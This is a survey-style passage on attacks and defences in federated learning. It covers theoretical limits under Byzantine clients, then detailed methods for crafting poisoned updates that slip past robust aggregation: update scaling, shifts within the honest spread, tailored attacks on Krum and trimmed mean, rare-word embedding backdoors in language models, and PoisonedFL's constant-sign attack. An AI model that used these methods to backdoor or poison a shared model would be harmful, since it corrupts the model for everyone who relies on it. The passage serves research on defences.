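Even when fewer than half of the clients are corrupted, following the majority can fail, because an unusual honest client can look just like a corrupted one. Suppose 90 hospitals report an average stay of 5 days and ten report 14 days. The server has to estimate the average over the honest hospitals, given these reports and the fact that ten hospitals are corrupted. If the ten with long stays are corrupted, the right answer is 5 days. If they are honest specialist hospitals and the corrupted ones are among the other 90, the right answer is 6 days. The reports are the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least half a day in one of them.

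The error is proportional to how much honest hospitals can differ. If they were known to be alike, the server could discard the ten outliers without risk. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, extended this argument to training a model. Their measure of heterogeneity uses gradients. A client's gradient gᵢ gives the direction and rate at which the error on its data rises as the parameters w change, and ḡ is the average gradient of the honest clients. Allouah and colleagues assume that for every w,

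average of ‖gᵢ(w) − ḡ(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ(w)‖²

where the average runs over the honest clients. G covers the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, where ḡ is zero. B describes how fast the disagreement may grow as the model moves away from that point. They prove that no method can guarantee any bounded error if

α ≥ 1 / (2 + B²)

When B = 0, the formula gives the familiar breakdown point of one half. B is larger in an example with 100 clients and a single parameter w. The best value of w is 0 for 25 clients and 1,000 for another 25, and w doesn't affect the loss of the remaining 50. If the clients at 1,000 are corrupted, a third of the 75 honest clients have gradient w and the rest have gradient 0. The average gradient is w/3, and its square is w²/9. The average squared deviation from it is 2w²/9, twice as large, so B² is 2. The formula then gives a breakdown point of 1/4,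 which equals the corrupted share of 25 clients in 100.

This example, a simplified version of the proof, shows why the threshold falls. The 50 neutral clients can't help the server decide between 0 and 1,000, so the adversary only has to match the number of honest clients whose data bear on the question. If only ten honest hospitals out of 100 treat a disease, then B² is 8 and ten corrupted hospitals are enough to make the model's behaviour on that disease arbitrary.

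Even below the breakdown point, some error is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues prove that the loss on the honest clients' data (the quantity that training minimizes) must exceed its minimum by at least

(G² / 8c) · α / (1 − (2 + B²)α)

where c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The table gives the part of the bound that depends on α.

| Corrupted share α | B² = 0 | B² = 2 | B² = 8 |
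|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 5% | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| 9% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.17 | no limit |
| 20% | 0.33 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 24% | 0.46 | 6.0 | no limit |

When α is 1%, the heterogeneity measured by B hardly matters. It becomes important only as α approaches the breakdown point, where a few more corrupted clients can make a large difference. The hospital example corresponds to the B² = 0 column, and the formula gives its half-day error exactly.

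Allouah and colleagues also trained a model on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine clients that reversed the sign of their updates. Four robust aggregation rules all failed once the Byzantine share exceeded one quarter. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but B is hard to measure, and the failure of four rules doesn't prove that every rule would fail.

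For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, Allouah and colleagues show that B² never needs to exceed 2L/c − 1, where L is the sharpest curvature of any honest client's loss. This bound can be very pessimistic. If L is ten times c, it gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point below 5%. In one of their experiments, three of the ten clients were Byzantine and each honest client held a single data point, yet a robust method still learned a linear model under four types of attack.

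The robust methods that Allouah and colleagues analyse can match the unavoidable error up to a constant factor, but they break down at a smaller corrupted share than the theory allows. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, obtain a similar guarantee for losses whose curvature can increase with their slope. Their guarantee also includes an error term that remains however many rounds are run, but vanishes when honest clients hold similar data. Their theorem proves only that the remaining error is no larger than this term, so a better method might still reduce it, although they call the term a fundamental limit.

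### Data poisoning and Byzantine clients

The corrupted hospitals in the example could do all their damage with false records, even if their software computed the average stay correctly. This suggests that data poisoning may be as harmful as any attack can be. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves this for one kind of error.

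When some clients' entire datasets are poisoned, any method that learns from gradients can be left with a final loss on honest data that exceeds the minimum by at least the order of αG²/c. A robust method keeps this excess to the same order even against Byzantine clients. A server that defends against Byzantine clients therefore loses at most a constant factor if the clients only poison their data.

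Data poisoning also slows training down. Each honest client computes its update from a sample of examples, so the updates vary by chance. Without an attack, this noise averages out over many clients. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed to average it out grows at least in proportion to (1 + f)/N. With ten poisoned clients (f = 10), this lower bound is eleven times as high as with none.

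An adversary with 10% of all data might control some clients entirely or a tenth of the examples on every client. Farhadkhani and colleagues report that the error is proportional to the variation between clients in the first case, and to the variation between examples on the same client in the second. They conclude that corrupting whole clients is the stronger attack in practice, because clients often differ a lot. But it is the weaker attack if all clients hold similar data, which fits the result of Konstantinov and colleagues.

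The model has to work on new data as well as fit the honest clients' data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, find that Byzantine clients can be worse in this respect. They use uniform stability, which limits how much the model's expected loss on any input can change if any one honest training example is replaced and the model is retrained. A model that depends heavily on individual examples may have memorized them instead of learning a general pattern. If the expected change is never more than 0.01, the average gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data is also at most 0.01.

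For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues calculate how much instability the corrupted clients can add when the server averages the N − f updates that agree most closely. The table applies their formulas to 100 clients. It omits constant factors and a common factor that grows with the number of rounds, so its values are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

| Corrupted clients | Data poisoning | Byzantine clients |
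|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | at most 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.67 | at least 1.4 |
| 49 | 0.96 | at least 4.9 |

The values for data poisoning are f/(N − f), where f of the N clients are corrupted, and Boudou and colleagues prove that they are correct up to a constant factor. The lower bound for Byzantine clients is √(f/(N − 2f)), which would give 0.35 for one corrupted client in ten, but the proof requires at least a third of the clients to be corrupted. Below a third, they have only the upper bound √(f/(N − f)), and they leave open whether Byzantine clients are worse by an order of magnitude or only by a constant factor. In their simulations with 15 clients, a Byzantine attack caused a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data than the worst data poisoning did, for every number of corrupted clients from one to seven.

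Without an attack, the model's sensitivity to a single example is one divided by the total number of examples, or about 0.00001 for 90 honest clients with 1,000 examples each. Ten poisoned clients can make the model about 10,000 times as sensitive in the worst case.

Byzantine clients have an advantage because they can react to other clients' updates. In Boudou and colleagues' proof, half of the honest clients send one value and half send its opposite. The Byzantine clients watch these updates and push the model in one direction as long as the updates stay the same. Changing one record at an honest client slightly changes its update. The Byzantine clients notice and behave differently for the rest of training, so one record determines where the model ends up. This attack assumes that they can see the other clients' updates. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates, but a Byzantine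 client might still notice the change in the shared model.

Clients with poisoned data have to choose their data in advance, but they can still exploit sudden jumps in the aggregation rule's output. Suppose there are three clients, and the server averages the two updates that are closest together. Two honest clients send 0 and −1, and a corrupted one sends 0.999, so the server averages 0 and 0.999. If one of the first client's 100 records changes and its update becomes −0.01, the closest pair is now −0.01 and −1, and the average jumps from about +0.5 to about −0.5. The damage is limited because an update computed from poisoned data can't be larger than the largest gradient that any data could produce.

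The two papers' results are compatible because they measure different things. Farhadkhani and colleagues study optimization, which depends on how accurately the server estimates the right direction in each round. A corrupted client can distort that estimate just as badly with false records as with false updates. Boudou and colleagues study how much the result depends on single examples, which is affected by whether corrupted clients can react to those examples.

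The papers also make different assumptions about honest clients' data. Farhadkhani and colleagues let honest clients draw new examples in every round, while Boudou and colleagues give each client a fixed dataset that it reuses. A hospital that trains on the same records for hundreds of rounds is closer to the fixed-dataset case. A phone that takes part only once can't train repeatedly on its own messages, so Farhadkhani and colleagues' assumption probably fits it better.

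The gap's practical importance is also uncertain. To relate instability to errors on new data, Boudou and colleagues construct a special case with one example per client. In this case, the difference between error on training data and error on new data equals the instability divided by 4(N − f), which is 240 with 60 honest clients. Byzantine clients still do more harm than poisoned data here, but both cause much smaller errors than the table might suggest.

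### Worst cases and typical data

The bound μ^(1−q) guarantees an attacker some success on every learning problem, whereas each floor in this section shows only that the error must be that high on at least one problem. For the pooled floors and the breakdown point, that problem is usually artificial, with two balanced possibilities.

Small changes to such a problem can make the attack useless. If rare applicants made up 30% of the loan data instead of 11.1%, the training set would contain 27% rare applicants with the correct label and 10% with the wrong one, and a learner that followed the majority would make no mistakes. If they made up 5%, the wrong labels would outnumber the correct ones, but only 5% of decisions would be affected. The harm therefore depends on how much of the data belongs to groups small enough for the adversary's labels to outnumber the correct ones. A dataset with many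 rare groups that the model must learn separately is closer to the worst case than one with a few large groups.

The breakdown point has the same limitation because it applies to all problems with a given B, and in many of them no honest client's data are as ambiguous as in the proof. G and B also aren't unique, since a larger G often allows a smaller B for the same clients.

The upper bounds, which limit the damage, are more useful for typical data because they apply to every problem that meets their assumptions. But they can be too loose to guarantee that training helps. Allouah and colleagues compared their bound with the measured loss of a linear model trained with 20 honest clients and up to 19 Byzantine ones. The bound and the measured loss rose similarly with the Byzantine share, but once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the bound allowed a higher loss than the model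 had before training.

The strongest guarantees also require a loss that falls steadily towards its minimum from every starting point, which neural networks generally don't have. For other losses, Allouah and colleagues can only guarantee that training reaches a region where the honest clients' average gradient is small. The gradient is also small when training stalls on a poor model, so this doesn't guarantee a good one.

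## How do attackers build harmful updates in practice?

In most published attacks, the attacker plans only one round ahead, picking the update that moves the server's combined update furthest from the honest one. This takes far less computation than simulating the rest of the training thousands of times, and the attacker has to guess only one round of honest updates. But the attacker loses the guarantee that comes with rejection sampling, and the update that does the most damage in one round may cancel the effect of the previous round's update.

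### The one-round problem

Let F be the aggregation rule and Δ₁, …, Δₕ the honest updates in a round, with average Δ̄. Each corrupted client in the round sends the same harmful update Δ′. Shejwalkar and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

maximize over Δ′: ‖Δ̄ − F(Δ′, …, Δ′, Δ₁, …, Δₕ)‖

The formula needs no separate condition about getting past the server's checks, because F already includes any filtering the server does. Suppose three honest clients send 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for some parameter, and two corrupted clients both send x. If the server takes a plain average, the result grows with x without limit. If it takes the median, the result is 0.4 whether x is 100 or 0.5, so the attacker may as well send 0.5, which looks less suspicious.

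An attacker rarely sees the honest clients' updates, but it can estimate them by running the normal training program on the corrupted clients' own data. The estimate improves as the attacker controls more clients and gets worse as data differ more between clients.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of damage, since a model can move a long way in some directions without making more mistakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore find the update's direction by running training in reverse, so that each step raises the error on ordinary data, and use the formula to set its length. An attacker who wants a backdoor instead wants the combined update to stay close to the honest one, apart from the planted behaviour.

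### Scaling an update to survive averaging

Averaging dilutes a single client's update, and the simplest remedy is to multiply the update before sending it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, had the attacker train a model X that does its normal job but also contains a backdoor. The corrupted client then sends

Δ′ = γ(X − wₜ)

where γ is one divided by the client's weight in the average. With 50 equally weighted clients, γ is 50. To raise a parameter from 0.30 to 0.34, the attacker sends 50 × 0.04 = 2, and the averaging shrinks this back to 0.04.

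The other 49 clients also move the parameter, but late in training their updates mostly cancel out. If they average 0.001, the parameter ends up at 0.341, and the backdoor probably survives. Early in training, they might average 0.03 in the same direction, taking the parameter to 0.37. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, across 10,000 rounds of training, backdoors from the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those from after round 1,000 tended to last.

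The attacker must control the software on at least one client, read the current model, and have examples of the inputs it wants the model to get wrong. The attacker doesn't need the other clients' updates.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object, picking ten of 100 clients each round. One corrupted client in one round was enough to make the model label nearly all cars that had a chosen feature as birds. Accuracy on the main task didn't suffer, and the backdoor faded over later rounds. When the attacker could strike repeatedly, controlling 1% of clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

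They also trained a word predictor on the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users, each acting as a client. By controlling 0.01% of the clients, the attacker could make the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word half the time. Data poisoning would need 0.5% of the clients according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% according to its results, which is 50 or 250 times as many.

A scaled update is unusually long, so the server can easily counter it by shrinking every update above a set length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this defense, with some added random noise, using 1,000 clients per round. The backdoor still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled at least 50 of those clients, which is much harder than controlling one. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacing the model with a scaled update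 as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than submitting backdoored updates over several rounds.

### Hiding within the honest spread

Many defences discard outliers, so an attacker can try to avoid being one. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, set each parameter j of the harmful update to

Δ′ⱼ = aⱼ + z · σⱼ

where aⱼ is the average of the honest updates, σⱼ is their standard deviation and z is the size of the shift. The shift can go in either direction. If the honest updates average +0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of one standard deviation downwards gives −0.04. This reverses the direction of learning, yet about one honest client in six sends something lower still.

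Baruch and colleagues calculate how large z can be if the attacker wants its value to become the median. With 24 corrupted clients out of 50, the attacker needs two honest clients further out than its own value, so that those two and the corrupted clients form a majority. Baruch and colleagues place the attacker's value where 2/50, or 4%, of a bell curve lies beyond it, which gives z = 1.75. But only 26 of the clients are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one client. To have two honest clients beyond its value on average, the attacker needs a tail of 2/26, or 7.7%, which gives z = 1.43.

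The same trick works on Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Two honest updates typically differ by √2 · σ in each parameter, because both vary. A harmful update has no random variation, so it differs from an honest one by √(1 + z²) · σ. At z = 1 the two distances are equal, but the harmful updates are also identical to each other, so the distance between them is zero. Krum is then likely to pick one of them and discard every honest update.

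Baruch and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, a fifth of them corrupted, and z = 1, a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum and by 45% under trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter. It fell by 52% under Bulyan, which combines the two. These must be relative falls, because the model reached only 59.6% without an attack. Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%, because a shift by a fifth of the clients moves the average by only a fifth of a standard deviation. With this share of clients corrupted, their formula allows a shift of only about 0.5 standard deviations, so the attack can still do damage beyond the range the formula guarantees.

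The attacker must control the corrupted clients' updates, but it can estimate aⱼ and σⱼ from those clients alone and doesn't need to know the server's rule. This estimate is reliable when all clients draw their data from the same distribution, as Baruch and colleagues assumed. In a federation of very different hospitals, a few corrupted ones might not represent the rest, although the wider spread of updates would also make harmful ones harder to detect.

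The attack is usually untargeted, but the same limits can conceal a backdoor. The attacker trains a backdoored model, then moves any parameter more than z standard deviations from the average back within that range. With 12 of 51 clients corrupted and z at only 0.2, adding a small bright square to CIFAR-10 test images made the model give the attacker's label to over 80% of them under each of the three robust rules, compared with 7% under plain averaging.

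### Tailoring the update to a known rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can search for its weak point. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, let w be the next shared model without an attack and w′ the next model with one. The vector s records whether each parameter would honestly rise (+1) or fall (−1). The attacker maximizes

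sᵀ(w − w′)

which rewards it for moving each parameter against its honest direction. Against Krum, the harmful update is −λs, where λ is the largest value found at which Krum still selects it. The other corrupted clients send almost the same update, so that it has close neighbours.

Attackers need a different approach against trimmed mean, which can fail even when it removes every corrupted value. Suppose eight honest clients send the values 1 through 8, and two corrupted clients send values just below 1. The server drops the two lowest values, which are corrupted, and the two highest, which are honest. It then averages 1 through 6 and gets 3.5 instead of the honest average of 4.5. The attack works because the server drops the corrupted values instead of the two lowest honest ones.

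Fang and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker sees every client's data and update, a case they use as an upper bound on the threat. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the corrupted clients' data and updates. The table shows the share of test images that neural networks got wrong when 20 of 100 clients were corrupted.

| Images and rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Tailored, partial knowledge | Tailored, full knowledge |
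|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Digits, median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Tissue samples, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| Tissue samples, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| Tissue samples, median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

In most cases, attackers gained surprisingly little from seeing the honest clients' updates. Krum did worst on the digits, probably because when it selects an attacker's update, that update replaces the whole model for that round.

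Fang and colleagues' attack is called static because it takes only the sign of each parameter's honest change and pushes all parameters equally hard. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a dynamic version,

Δ′ = Δ̄ + γω

in which the direction ω depends on the data and γ is as large as the rule permits. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it as much stronger than the static attack. But when they tried both kinds, along with their own reverse-training attack, at a corrupted share of 1%, robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. The large errors in the table depend heavily on a corrupted share of 20%.

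### Label flipping and the limits of bad data

The "flipped labels" column in the table comes from the simplest attack. If there are L classes, numbered from 0, the attacker changes each label l on its clients to

L − 1 − l

so that among ten digits, 0 becomes 9 and 3 becomes 6. It needs access only to the clients' data, and it can do this once, before training starts, without seeing the model. Like the tailored attacks, label flipping is untargeted. On the digits it had almost no effect under Krum or trimmed mean, though it more than doubled the error on tissue samples under trimmed mean.

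Data poisoning is usually weaker because the update has to come out of the training program. If the client holds a dataset D, it sends

Δ′ = Train(wₜ, D) − wₜ

and the attacker can choose only D. Suppose no single example can move a parameter by more than 0.01 in one step, and local training takes 20 steps. Each step uses the average over a batch, so no dataset can move the parameter by more than 0.2. A client with a weight of 1% then shifts the shared model by at most 0.002. A client that writes its own update can send 20 and shift the model by 0.2.

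An attacker also can't use training examples to set each parameter separately, as the attack within the honest spread requires, because each example moves many parameters at once. Searching for the most harmful data is slow, too. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that one such method took about ten days on part of a digit dataset and still did little damage.

An easier way for attackers to strengthen label flipping is to use more flipped data. In tests on handwritten characters, more data produced larger updates that raised the model's error further. If the server discards outliers, the attacker has to limit the amount of flipped data so that its update isn't filtered out. The attacker can also replace each label with the one to which a stand-in model assigns the lowest probability, but neither way of flipping was better on every dataset tested. Capping how much data each client may contribute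 counters the use of extra flipped data.

These results are consistent with Farhadkhani and colleagues' proof that poisoned data can be as harmful as arbitrary updates, up to a constant factor. The proof concerns the worst learning problem for a given amount of heterogeneity, and classifying digits is a much easier problem.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

A backdoor lasts longer if honest clients rarely train on similar data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor for green cars faded sooner than one for cars in front of a striped wall. They suspect that green cars are more similar to the honest clients' pictures, so honest updates overwrite the backdoor. In the word predictor, a backdoor with a common opening phrase, such as "like driving", also faded quickly.

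Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, took this idea further. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. The attacker picks a very rare word as the trigger and changes only its embedding e, choosing

e* = argmin over e of the average loss(model(x′; e), y′)

where x′ is an ordinary text with the trigger word inserted and y′ is the label that the attacker wants. All other parameters come from normal training, so the model behaves normally on texts without the trigger.

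Honest clients almost never encounter the word, so their updates to its embedding are close to zero. Suppose the attacker changes one number in the embedding by +1 and nine honest clients don't change it. Plain averaging reduces the change to +0.1, but honest updates do little to reverse it in later rounds, and the attacker can add to it whenever the server picks the attacker's client again.

But the rest of the model keeps changing, so an embedding that works now may not work 20 rounds later. Yoo and Kwak therefore train the embedding against several versions of the model, including ones the corrupted client received in earlier rounds. The attacker must control the client's software and data but doesn't need to know other clients' data.

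Tests of the attack used 100 clients, with ten picked per round. On a set of newsgroup posts with 1% of clients corrupted, the final model gave the attacker's label to between 87% and 98% of texts containing a trigger. The attack did best when clients' data differed most. On film-review sentences, it reached 98% to 99% with 0.5% of clients corrupted. Since 0.5% of 100 clients is half a client, the tests simulated that share by having one corrupted client take part every 20th round, which matches the average rate.

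The backdoor also persisted under several defences, including limits on update length, though it worked less well. Newer defences try to remove the backdoor while keeping the client's other contributions. *FedSurrogate* (2026), for example, replaces the layers where the backdoor is concentrated with those of a similar client that the server trusts.

### Pushing in the same direction every round

Choosing the most harmful update separately in each round has a weakness, because the most harmful direction keeps changing. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how many signs in the harmful updates flipped from one round to the next. They trained a model on handwritten digits, using trimmed mean to combine updates, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, about 10% of the signs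 flipped per round during most of the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later the rate rose above 40%, the harmful updates largely cancelled each other out, and the model recovered.

Small changes to a parameter add up much faster when they all go in the same direction. If an attacker moves a parameter by 0.01 per round in a constant direction, it will have moved by 1.0 after 100 rounds. If the direction instead flips at random with a probability of 40% per round, the parameter typically ends up only about 0.12 from where it started.

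Xie and colleagues therefore choose a random direction at the start and keep it. Their attack, PoisonedFL, aims for the largest total movement over all T rounds that has the signs in s:

maximize ‖Σₜ Fₜ‖ subject to sign(Σₜ Fₜ) = s

Here Fₜ is the combined update in round t, and s is a list of random +1s and −1s, one for each parameter. A model that moves far enough in almost any random direction stops working, so the attacker doesn't need to know which direction is most harmful. It can't solve this problem in advance without knowing the future updates, so each fake client sends

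Δ′ = k ⊙ s

in every round, where ⊙ means that each sign is multiplied by its own magnitude in k. The attacker sets the magnitudes by looking at how the shared model has just changed, so that its updates resemble honest ones in size.

The attacker also checks whether the attack is working. If the server is filtering out the harmful updates, the model's recent changes should match about half of the signs in s. With a million parameters, chance would produce 500,000 matches, give or take about 500, so a match rate of even 50.2% is strong evidence that the updates are reaching the model. If the match rate is no better than chance, the attacker sends smaller updates. This feedback from the real training partly replaces the simulations that a full re-running attack would need.

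Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets with plain averaging and eight defences. They added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so α was one sixth. The error rate rose by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did about as badly as random guessing, or worse. The attacker didn't know the defence or any honest client's data.

PoisonedFL did need to see the shared model in nearly every round, which is easy for an attacker who controls a sixth of all clients. Xie and colleagues argue that fake clients make that share realistic, because one laptop can imitate many phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system can keep such fakes out. In a system with hundreds of millions of phones, an attacker would need tens of millions of fakes to reach a sixth of all clients. PoisonedFL therefore seems a more serious threat to small, open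 federations than to Gboard.

Constant signs might reveal the fake clients, since honest updates change direction more often. Xie and colleagues built a detector based on this, then evaded it by flipping a small random portion of the signs in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly. *EnCAgg* (2026) proposes a defence that groups similar updates to resist poisoning that changes over time. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which the corrupted clients don't coordinate.

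## What can the server do with the updates it receives?

The server can replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that limits how far a few clients can pull the result. Such rules stop most crude attacks by a minority of clients. They do much less against corrupted clients whose updates are only slightly wrong, and they can suppress honest clients whose data are unusual. The server can also train many separate models and combine their predictions by vote. It can use the vote count to prove that a few corrupted clients didn't change a particular prediction, but each model learns from much less data.

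### Five updates, one of them adversarial

Suppose five clients each send an update to a single parameter. The four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.075. The corrupted client sends 10, which raises the plain average of all five to 2.86.

Under norm bounding, the server shortens every update that exceeds a length limit C and then averages as usual. It replaces each update Δᵢ with

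Δᵢ · min(1, C / ‖Δᵢ‖)

which keeps the update's direction. With a limit of 1.5, the 10 becomes 1.5 and the average is 1.16.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, here 1.1. For the trimmed mean, it drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With f = 1 it drops 0.9 and 10, and the other three average 1.13.

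Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the N − f − 2 nearest other updates, then keeps only the update with the lowest total. Here each update has two neighbours that count:

| Update | Nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
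| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 75.7 + 79.2 = 154.9 |

Krum therefore picks 1.0. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. A common choice is m = N − f, which here selects the four honest updates, so the result is their mean, 1.075.

The attacker doesn't have to send 10, though. The next table shows what happens if it sends −10 or 0.85 instead.

| Rule | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends −10 | Attacker sends 0.85 |
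|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.86 | −1.14 | 1.03 |
| Norm-bounded average, limit 1.5 | 1.16 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, four kept | 1.075 | 1.075 | 0.96 |

Norm bounding looks good against a malicious update of 10 partly because that update points in the same direction as the honest ones. Against −10, it loses almost half of the honest update.

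### How many corrupted clients each rule tolerates

Norm bounding doesn't require the server to guess the number of corrupted clients. With equal weights, changing one client's update moves the average by at most 2C/N. In the example, this limit is 0.6, which is the whole gap between 1.16 and 0.56. The limit applies to a single round, so the damage can add up over many rounds. A lower C reduces the damage but also shortens honest updates.

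The median keeps each parameter within the range of the honest clients' values as long as fewer than half of the clients are corrupted. Under the same condition, the trimmed mean gives the same guarantee if the server trims at least as many values from each end as there are corrupted clients. Any corrupted value that survives the trimming must then lie within the honest range.

Krum and Multi-Krum require N ≥ 2f + 3, so they can tolerate one corrupted client among five, or 48 among 100. A corrupted update has at most f − 1 corrupted neighbours, so this requirement ensures that at least two of the neighbours counted in its score are honest. The corrupted update therefore can't get a low score without being fairly close to honest updates.

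These conditions matter in small consortia. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) examined collaborations of four and six medical institutions. With four, Krum can't tolerate even one corrupted client, and a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is the same as the median.

Staying within the honest range of every parameter also doesn't guarantee that the server keeps what honest clients have learned. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each has learned something about a different parameter. The average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but taking the median of each parameter gives (0, 0, 0), so the server learns nothing from any of them.

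Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) explain in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* that a server can guarantee its result is a weighted average of the honest updates only if f < N/(d + 1). Here f is the number of corrupted clients, N is the total number of clients and d is the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million clients to tolerate a single corrupted one. The paper proposes a looser requirement based on the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. If most clients are honest, the server can always keep the result within about 1.41 radii of the ball's centre.

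Other researchers measure the distance from the honest average. A server that ignored every update would be perfectly robust and learn nothing, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, so a useful guarantee has to keep the result close to what honest clients would have produced. The usual definition calls a rule F robust if

‖F(Δ₁, …, Δ_N) − Δ̄‖² ≤ κ · average of ‖Δᵢ − Δ̄‖²

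where Δ̄ is the honest average and the average on the right runs over the honest clients. The number κ compares the squared error with the honest clients' own spread. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, list formulas for the guaranteed κ of several rules, which give these values:

| Rule | α = 1% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
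|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

These are upper limits, and the actual error is often far smaller. In the example with the attacker at 10, the guarantee for the median allows an error of 0.39, but the actual error is 0.025. As the corrupted share approaches zero, the trimmed mean's limit in the table also approaches zero, while the limits for the median and Krum stay at 4 and 6. This is partly because the median and Krum can be far from the average even when every client is honest, as in the example of the three clients with different knowledge.

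If all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, they differ only by chance, and these rules work well. For losses with a single, clearly curved minimum, Yin and colleagues prove that training with the trimmed mean gets the parameters right up to an error of about

α/√n + 1/√(nN)

ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the number of parameters, and that no method can do better than this. With 100 clients, 1,000 examples each and α = 10%, both terms are about 0.003, so the attack roughly doubles the error. The median adds a term of 1/n, or 0.001.

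### Small shifts that look honest

When the attacker in the example sends 0.85, its update is exactly as far from the honest average as the honest client's 1.3. No rule can determine from these five numbers which of the two is corrupted. Multi-Krum keeps 0.85 and discards 1.3 because the other honest updates are closer to 0.85. All four rules meant to remove outliers produce results further from the honest average than the plain average is.

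Baruch and colleagues' attack exploits this weakness by keeping corrupted updates within the spread of the honest ones. Malkani found that such an attack can barely change overall accuracy while seriously harming one participant. He trained a heart-disease model with four hospitals, one of them corrupted, and shifted each parameter of the corrupted update by one standard deviation. Of the attacks he tried, this one did the least harm on average, but the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 percentage points of accuracy when the server used the median, compared with only 0.3 when it used plain averaging.

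A server that monitors only the average accuracy would miss this. It would need results from each hospital, and a corrupted hospital could falsify its own results too.

### Honest clients that look like outliers

Malkani also measured how much the rules reduce performance when no client attacks. He used heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer survival records from six regions and skin-lesion records from six centres. The server weighted all clients equally and was configured for one corrupted client. The figures are accuracy for heart disease, the percentage of patient pairs ranked in the right order for breast cancer, and accuracy averaged over lesion types for skin lesions. Krum and Multi-Krum don't work with four hospitals.

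| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | – | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Centred clipping is similar to norm bounding, but the server limits each update's distance from a reference point, such as the previous round's combined update, rather than its length. It lost almost no accuracy here, whereas Krum, which discards the updates from five of the six clients in each round, lost more than half the accuracy on skin lesions.

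The median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping all reduced the influence of whichever client sent the most distant updates. In the heart-disease data, that client was the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients. In the skin data, it was the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images but, under the median, had only about half the influence it would have had if all clients counted equally. Distance alone doesn't show whether an unusual client is a small hospital with odd patients or the one with the most useful data.

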